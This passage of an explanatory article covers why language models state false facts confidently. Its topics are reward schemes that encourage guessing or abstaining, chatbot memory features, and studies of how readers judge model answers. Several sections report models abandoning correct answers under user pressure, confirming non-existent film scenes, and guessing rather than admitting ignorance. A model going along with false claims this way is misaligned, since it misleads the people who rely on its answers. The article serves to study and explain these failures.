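| Model | Right, no rubric stated | Wrong, no rubric stated | Open-rubric score, L = 0 | Open-rubric score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
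| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and right answers by seven, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at both penalties.

Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of zero, so the researchers replaced the agreement check there with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers. The open rubric made this switch possible by showing which kind of test the model was taking. The improvement at that penalty therefore does not show that abstaining stopped lowering scores.

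The check also improves scores when errors are penalised but the question doesn't mention the penalty. With an unstated penalty of one, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rubric without using the check raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18. When the prompt instead told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had evidently been withholding some correct answers.

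The models still guessed too often when the penalty for errors was high. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Like semantic entropy, the check misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

### Other pressures in post-training

Post-training can encourage guessing even if no developer looks at a leaderboard, possibly because of the people or models that rate replies. A rater who cannot check a fact may prefer a direct answer to a hesitant one, which would teach the model to sound sure. The WildBench instructions show how a grading rule could produce that preference, but not how human raters behave. GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, which is consistent with this effect, but its post-training involved more than ratings of tone.

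Fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers, can also cause factual errors when the examples contain facts that the model lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the training facts were new to a model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had learned before fine-tuning. This is probably because such examples teach a model to produce an answer whether or not it has one stored. Stopping the training early prevented much of the increase in mistakes.

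*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training on the same models. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, answered without access to documents. The abstention column shows the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
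| Rewards that treat abstaining as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning that includes "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewards of +1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers made the model less accurate and stopped it from ever declining to answer. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 10.2. Both rose because the model attempted the 15% of questions it used to decline.

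Rewards of this second kind are standard in training models to reason. Software gives the model 1 point if its final answer is right and none if it is wrong, regardless of how sure the model was. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. On similar questions, its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the model became more confident but barely more accurate, and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

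### PersonQA and later system cards

OpenAI's own tests drew attention to the problem in 2025. On April 16, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests, PersonQA, compared them with the older model o1 on questions about publicly known facts about people.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right minus wrong |
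|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The last two columns are calculated as if both published rates were shares of all questions. The card does not state this, but its figures suggest it. If so, o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. o3 ranks first on accuracy, but o1 ranks first if each wrong answer loses one point.

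OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that o4-mini knows less because it is smaller, but said the cause needed more research. Rewards for final answers would produce this pattern, but OpenAI did not test that explanation in the card. o1 and o3 also differed much less on SimpleQA, where their rates of wrong answers were 44% and 51%. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines about models getting worse.

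Kalai and colleagues cite a comparison in GPT-5's system card between a small reasoning version of GPT-5 and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. The GPT-5 model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Yet the older model had slightly higher accuracy, 24% against 22%.

When Kalai and colleagues later ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini themselves, o4-mini, the older model, was again more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%. They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored low in the ordinary test because it declined questions, not because it knew less.

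Later system cards have often used different tests, so their results do not form a single trend. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives error rates on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, as judged by an AI grader that can search the web. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made at least one major error in 7.3% of its responses, GPT-5.1 in 8.8% and GPT-5.2 in 5.8%. These rates are much lower than those for PersonQA, but everyday prompts are also easier than questions chosen to provoke mistakes.

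*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard, up from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure about 12.9%. The remaining answers, about 27%, were presumably wrong. Although the model has far more factual knowledge than o3 had, it still answers many questions it should decline.

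### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues kept the reward for a right answer and added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = Z − (c − Z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01.

If an answer has a probability q of being right, the best confidence to state is exactly q, which gives an expected reward of q². Because q² grows with q, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot do better by giving an obviously false answer with 0% confidence, because that would earn nothing. In the Allspark example, the best reply would be "the Allspark, 69% sure", which is still wrong but warns the reader that it might be.

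The new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the questions the model had trained for, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other question sets, the error was 0.21, which was less than half the error with ordinary rewards but still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to two answers that could not both be true.

Replies were also longer, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 0.09. A version for mathematics that first learned from 500 written analyses was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

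### Rewards for abstaining

The training method in *TruthRL* gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers fell more than Llama's did, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

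The training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, and both score −1, training favors neither over the other. If the abstention scores 0 instead, training favors it over the wrong answer.

*TruthRL* found that the model did not drift towards abstaining on everything, because groups of replies that included a right answer trained it to answer. *KARL* (2026), however, describes a failure called abstention collapse. When every sampled reply to a question is either wrong or an abstention, the reward always favours abstaining. Once all the replies abstain, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it might later have found the answer.

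The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an admission of uncertainty the same full point as a right answer. By the threshold rule, no guess can then beat abstaining, and a model could earn a perfect score by never answering.

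The trained model did not adopt the policy that would have earned the most reward. It abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one trivia test and 27.5% in a set of hard science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the easiest way to raise the reward without changing the model much is to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with abstentions. Training may stop well short of the best policy calculated for a reward.

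### One model for several thresholds

A fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold for answering every question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. But the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and it declined questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

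Training the model to state its confidence, and having software withhold answers below a set threshold, worked better. On SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, the model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a modest result, since a model that is usually wrong can be well calibrated just by reporting low confidence.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the original failure to a detail of GRPO. Take a group with one abstention and three wrong answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer is one, the abstention scores 0.75 above the group's average. If the penalty is nine, it scores 6.75 above. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also nine times larger, so the result is 1.73 in both cases. The model therefore gets the same push towards abstaining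 whatever penalty the prompt sets.

They removed the division. They also scaled down the largest penalties gradually during training, because questions with thresholds close to 100% would otherwise have dominated it. When the accuracy target stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

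Those averages cover eight tests, several of them in mathematics and science. Closed-book factual questions were much harder. On SimpleQA Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell short of the stated target by an average of 36.8 points, hardly better than the 37.2 points after ordinary training. It answered less often, so its average penalised score improved from −0.309 to −0.132, but abstaining on every question would have scored zero. He and colleagues suggest that a model has less room to separate good answers from bad ones when it lacks most of the facts.

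### Objections to rewarding abstention

Many users want a best guess. Someone trying to remember a film may be glad of a wrong title that jogs their memory, and a programmer can run doubtful code to see whether it works. Training a model to decline such requests would make it less useful without preventing much harm. An open rubric can allow for these cases by stating that wrong answers carry no penalty, so that the model should guess.

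A hedged answer is often better than a flat answer or a refusal. "I think it was the Matrix, but I'm not certain" gives the user the information and a warning. Tests that score replies only as right, wrong or abstaining give no credit for the warning. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and that tests should be designed to handle hedged replies.

A model that declines too many questions also fails its users. For a comparison in *TruthRL*, researchers asked Qwen2.5 7B each training question 256 times and labelled the question "I don't know" if every answer was wrong. Fine-tuning on those labels cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but it also cut right answers by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

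The hardest objection to open rubrics is that real questions rarely come with a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests, which also omit penalties, are closer to normal use in this respect. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, whereas an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and neither user is likely to mention a confidence threshold. A model could respond correctly to every stated penalty and still misjudge an unstated one. Developers can put a default threshold in the standing instructions, but that would set one level of caution for people whose questions carry very different risks.

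## Memory, corrections and repeated errors

If a user points out that the object in the 1986 film is the Matrix, a chatbot will usually apologise and use the right name for the rest of the conversation. The next day it may tell someone else that the object is the Allspark. A chatbot draws on information from three places, and an ordinary correction changes only one of them, the context window, which is the text the model can take into account while it writes a reply.

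| | Weights | Context window | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | What the model learned in training | The current conversation, the developer's instructions and any text that software adds | Notes and past chats, mostly about the user |
| Whom it affects | Everyone who uses the model | One user, in one conversation | One user, in later conversations |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer changes or replaces the model | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the window | Until the user or the software changes or deletes it |
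| Effect of telling the chatbot "It was the Matrix" | None at the time | "Matrix" becomes much more likely in later replies | None, unless the product saves the correction and retrieves it later |

### Where a fact came from

People often forget where they learned something, but they can sometimes trace a mistake to its origin, such as having seen the 2007 film first. A language model's weights don't record which page taught it that Hot Rod opens the Matrix, and developers can't look this up either. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *HaluMem*, a test of memory products, that nobody can explicitly access, update or delete the knowledge in a model's weights.

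If a user asks a chatbot where it read that the Allspark destroys Unicron, the model produces a likely answer to that question too. It might name a real encyclopedia article that does not contain the claim, or an article that does not exist. The answer can also be right, because training text often links a claim to a source, as in "according to TFWiki". In that case the model has learned a fact about TFWiki, which is different from remembering the page that shaped its answer.

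### A correction that lasts one conversation

Suppose a friend who loves films makes the Allspark mistake at dinner and someone corrects her. She will probably remember the correction, perhaps because it was embarrassing, and the other guests remember it too. If she often gets such things wrong, they learn to check what she says about Transformers while still trusting her on other subjects.

A chatbot's mistake has none of these effects. If a model names the Allspark 15% of the time and 1,000 people ask about the film, about 150 of them get the false answer. Even if all 150 correct it, about 150 of the next 1,000 will get the same answer, because the model's weights have not changed. Each of them sees one confident reply and cannot know that others have already corrected it.

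Chatbots have a general reputation for making things up, but users can't tell from that which answers to doubt. Published error rates are more precise, though they describe whole subjects or tests. A company may also replace the model before users have learned its weak points.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save

By late 2026, all three products could carry information from one conversation to the next. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a cue such as "remember I'm travelling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that builds memories from past chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a more capable version of this process, explains that the older notes tended to go stale. In its example, ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore to a user who is back in California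 and asks for a takeaway that is still open. The newer process is meant to revise such a note once the trip is over.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches them only when something in them seems likely to help, and may then show a list headed "Sources" under the reply. That list covers personal material, such as an old chat, and cannot show where the model learned the plot of a film. Users can correct what ChatGPT has remembered, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a note made from it.

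Claude saves notes by topic during chats, about things such as the user's work, the people in their life and how they like replies written. The user can read and edit every topic in the settings. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats and add relevant passages to the current conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that a fix to one topic applies to every conversation from then on, which in context means only that user's conversations.

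Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how Gemini saves facts and preferences on request and can consult past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending the use of past chats to free accounts everywhere except Europe, where it was due later. Subscribers in the United States could also let Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history. A user who wants Gemini to forget something from a connected app has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Google warns that Gemini might still find the information if the user does only one of these.

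All three companies describe their memory features as text stored outside the model, rather than as a way of changing it. Software adds this text to the context window when it seems relevant, so the model's general knowledge should stay the same. A correction could still reach the weights through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a separate setting on. But one conversation would be a tiny part of a later model's training data, and a mistaken correction could get in the same way.

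A user can ask ChatGPT or Claude to remember that the 1986 Transformers film features the Matrix, and will probably get the right answer in later chats if the software retrieves the note. The note won't help other users. If the user misremembers the film and asks the chatbot to remember the Allspark instead, the note may make the error more likely in every later chat about the film.

### Memories that are false or missing

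OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's memory has improved but still fails fairly often. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT scored 82.8% for recalling facts about users in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, and 75.1% for staying accurate over time, up from 52.2%.

HaluMem tests each stage of a memory system separately. Chen and colleagues built long simulated conversations between users and an assistant, covering 10 to 20 years of each user's life, and marked about 15,000 facts that a memory system should save or update. They tested six memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot. GPT-4o answered questions about the users and also judged the results.

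The table gives results for the shorter conversations. "Accuracy of entries" is an average score for how well the saved entries matched the conversation. Zep has no figures in two columns because it offers no way to list what it has saved.

| System | Facts saved | Accuracy of entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 15% | 18% |
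| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 62% | 25% | 19% | 26% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 19% | 28% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 22% | 24% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% | 22% | 23% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 30% | 35% |

The updates are the closest match to a user's correction, and five of the six systems missed more than half of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the previous stage, since a system can't update a fact it never saved. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less, but few facts reached that stage, so the figure is not very informative.

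False memory entries came from both the user's and the assistant's messages. One simulated user said a new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider an old dislike, but the system saved "Dislikes parrots". In another case, the assistant wrongly recalled a friend's name as Mark. The user corrected it to Joseph, but the system saved Mark.

The researchers also had the assistant mention details that the user never confirmed. MemOS, which saved the most true facts, ignored only 45% of these details in the shorter conversations and 29% in the longer ones. A memory system can thus store a chatbot's own error as fact and bring it back in later conversations.

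Several of the test's authors also helped develop MemOS, the system with the best overall results. The test did not include the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and it covers facts about users' lives, not films.

Tests from 2026 look more closely at how models use saved memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes factual questions whose answers should not depend on the user, paired with saved memories that point to a wrong answer. These memories reflect ordinary habits or familiarity rather than obvious falsehoods. A similar case would be a user who has often chatted about the 2007 film and then asks about the 1986 one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether models and memory systems avoid relying on entries that are no longer valid. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tries to catch contradictions before a system saves them, because later reasoning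 can build on a false entry and compound the error.

### Scenes that do not exist

A chatbot can also accept a false claim from the user within a single conversation. ChatGPT's invented scene in *Good Will Hunting* led to a larger study at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 of the highest-rated films on IMDb. The researchers checked that the model had information about the film, asked for its favourite character and scene, and then asked about the scene with the Hitler reference. In a follow-up, they insisted that they meant an explicit reference.

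In another test, each of five models wrote two true and two false statements about every film. The same model then judged the statements in a separate conversation, without seeing which ones it had labelled false. Finally, the researchers showed the model its own two false statements, presented as a user's favourite scenes.

| Model | Confirmed a Hitler scene when first asked | Confirmed one by the follow-up | Accepted its own false scenes |
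|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | Very few |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 64.6% |

Some confirmations were correct, because 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler. The study's precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5 confirmed about 89% of the real references and 65% of the non-existent ones. Claude Opus 4 confirmed only about 7% of the non-existent ones, partly because it rarely confirmed such scenes at all, and it missed around 70% of the real ones.

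Gemini had judged 94% of its own statements correctly, so ignorance explains few of the false scenes it accepted. When the researchers praised a non-existent scene in the Indian film *3 Idiots* where the hero takes up a scholarship abroad, Gemini called it a "fantastic choice" and explained why it was so satisfying. GPT-5 was much firmer about its own false scenes than about false mentions of Hitler. A passing mention of Hitler could fit into almost any film, whereas a false scene often contradicts the plot, such as the recapture of the escaped prisoner in *The Shawshank Redemption*. A question that presupposes the Allspark in the 1986 film is more like a false scene, but less blatant because the film does have a powerful object.

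The researchers had no independent check on most of the statements, so some supposed falsehoods may have been true, and a model would have been right to accept them. The models date from mid-2025. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* notes that the versions people use on the web may behave differently from those developers access through code.

The study pushed models towards falsehoods but did not test how they respond when a user corrects them with facts. The project's leader, Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, blurred this distinction in an article in Stuff (2026), which opens with the plausible claim that a model may stand by a false reply when a user challenges it with facts.

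### Right answers abandoned under pressure

Models also give up correct answers when a user disagrees. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model with several kinds of objection. The objections led the models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but the same objections led them to correct a wrong first answer only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

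Suppose a model like these answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly, and a user objects to every answer. With rates of 42% and 13%, it loses 336 right answers and gains 26, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 49%. If a is the share of first answers that are right, objecting to everything raises accuracy only when:

0.13 × (1 − a) > 0.42 × a

This holds only if a is below about 24%. A user who objects mainly to wrong answers would do better, but such a user already has some idea of which answers are wrong.

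Larger models vary widely in how often they abandon a right answer when given an argument for a wrong one. For *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice exam questions. In a fresh conversation, each model answered the question and, if it was right, received an argument for a wrong option. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model, abandoned 17.5%. The arguments contained no insults or appeals to authority, and making them longer had little effect on average. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them spot the flaws in the arguments.

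The models gave in more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself in an earlier session. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4%. Memory features could create a similar situation by retrieving an old chat in which the chatbot named the Allspark, though this study did not test them.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because a model may change its answer just from being asked again, they compared each objection with a replay without it. On moral questions, the models that gave way to a user's contrary opinion were often not the ones that gave way to a bare challenge. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38 percentage points, and a mild challenge moved it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. The same chatbot may therefore react quite differently to "I think it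 was the Matrix" and "Are you sure?"

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic. One model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected its answer, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new work. A single figure for how often a model changes its answer would not distinguish between these two reactions.

When a chatbot replies "You're right, it was The Matrix", its agreement is evidence for the correction only if it would have been less likely to agree with a false one. For some models the difference may be small. A chatbot's refusal to change its answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat a consistent error just as firmly as a fact.

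### Changing a fact in the weights

Even a true correction that the model accepts helps only one user. To stop the model from repeating the mistake with other users, its developer has to change the weights. Researchers can do this for single facts, despite the description in *HaluMem*. ROME, a method from 2022, treats part of the network as the memory of keys and values described earlier, and changes the weights in one layer so that the key for a subject produces a new value. In a standard demonstration, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

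Such an edit also affects other questions that partly match the same key. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the edit raises the score of "Matrix" by 3 when a question fully matches the key, as a question about the 1986 film does. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of "Matrix" by e³, or about 20. In the earlier worked example, its probability would rise from 31% to 90%. Now suppose a question about the 2007 film matches the key 40% as strongly. The score of "Matrix" rises by 1.2 there, which multiplies its odds by about 3.3. If its probability on that question was 5%, it is now 15%, so the edit that corrects the answer about the 1986 film makes an error about the 2007 film more likely.

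An edit can also be too narrow. Because of the reversal curse, a model that now names the Matrix when asked what destroys Unicron might still wrongly list the 1986 film when asked where the Allspark appears. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on corrected answers can cause new mistakes about older facts. Before developers can use any of these methods, someone has to notice the error and report it.

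## How readers and software try to catch the error

Readers can try to catch the Allspark error by considering how the reply sounds and what they already know. Software can ask the model the same question several more times or compare the reply with a source.

### Missing signs of ignorance

People who don't know a subject usually show it. A friend who barely remembers the 1986 film might pause, call the object "some sort of glowing ball" and mix up the robots' names, so nobody would rely on her answer.

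A chatbot's false reply has few of these signs. "Allspark" appears as quickly as "Matrix" would. It is also just as specific, because the model learned from text that names the objects in the films. The sentences around it may all be true. In the earlier sentence about Hot Rod, two of the three claims were correct, so a reader who checks one at random will probably find nothing wrong and may trust the others.

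Models can express doubt in words but seldom do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, reviews findings that they favour decisive answers over hedged ones and that their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites other work in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

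### Trust from earlier answers

A run of correct answers can make a reader more likely to believe a false one, but mainly when the reader learns that the earlier answers were correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 hard two-option questions, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

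The model gave arguments for the right answer in all, half or none of a student's first four conversations, and the student saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the model always gave arguments against the student's own answer. Students accepted the model's fifth answer 95% of the time if its first four had been right, 80% if two had been right and 61% if none had. When the fifth answer was false, 23 of the 24 students (96%) whose model had been right all four times still accepted it.

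These rates are high partly because the fifth question was one the student felt very unsure about. About 40% would have switched by chance. The model was also trying to persuade, unlike a chatbot that makes the Allspark mistake. Still, the students' average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The model's record affected how often people followed it only when they received feedback. In the paper's summary figures, people with feedback followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers do not treat that gap as real.

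Most chatbot users are closer to the people without feedback, since they ask about things they don't know and rarely learn the answer elsewhere. They can trust a model before it has built a good record. In the first conversation, when the model had no record, students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A fan who knows that Hot Rod and Unicron are in the film can check part of an answer, and those confirmed details may make the claim about the Allspark easier to believe. That is a poor inference, because models know famous facts better than obscure ones.

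Other studies find that people accept many wrong answers. In one comparison from *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), health workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. They followed 90% of the incorrect advice from a version presented as a friend, but 9.1% from a version presented as the health department. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right one. People who felt familiar with the subject also did worse.

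### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's own probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its readers can. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). In the main experiments, 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

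The researchers measured two gaps between the model and its readers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches the share of right answers. Readers did much worse, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because of overconfidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC.

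| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If a reader rated one right and one wrong answer, the right one would get the higher rating only about 60% of the time. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at this.

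Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation was 115 words and the median short one was 34. Across the three models, the readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Adding a paragraph about Cybertron to the Allspark answer might therefore make it more convincing without giving readers better reason to believe it.

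Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the people who rate replies during post-training may prefer long, detailed explanations, so the model learns to write them. They also suggest that once the model has written an answer, the text that most naturally follows is a justification of it.

They also varied the wording, starting replies with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers trusted the replies more when the wording was more certain. The researchers then kept only the ratings for replies whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched. The matched wording also did not make the readers' own answers more accurate, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. A reader who sees "I'm not sure it was the Allspark" has a reason to check, but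 still doesn't know that the correct answer is the Matrix.

### Hedges and confidence labels

Hedges help readers catch errors only if they appear on the incorrect answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI system's turns were wrong added a hedge to exactly those. People accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59% without the hedges, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed.

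A real chatbot has no answer key to show which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty instead. Of the hedged turns, 69% were wrong. Compared with the version without hedges, acceptance of those wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the right turns that were needlessly hedged fell further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. These differences were not statistically significant overall, so the pattern is tentative. If it is real, hedging some answers makes readers more likely to accept the errors that a chatbot states without a hedge.

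Labels outside the text can be misread, and their effect may not last. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they interpreted a confidence percentage differently. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct.

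Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, and 39 people said they never did. The most common methods were searching online and looking at the chatbot's sources, and the least common were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots. About 39% said that high stakes prompted them to check, but a question about a 1986 cartoon is not high-stakes.

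### Two errors that professionals missed

Carefully checking a chatbot's reply does not always catch an error, as Anthropic's lawyers found in 2025. Music publishers were suing the company over song lyrics, and Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, had submitted a written statement about sampling records of Claude's conversations. A footnote in the statement cited an article in *The American Statistician*. Dukanovic (2025), a lawyer for Anthropic, explained what went wrong in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*.

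A colleague had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The article is "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) shows that the footnote called it "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and credited Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel.

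The legal team clicked the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's point and corrected the volume and page numbers. But they missed the incorrect title and authors, along with smaller errors in two other citations. The correct link may have made the mistake harder to see, because it led to an article that supported the statement.

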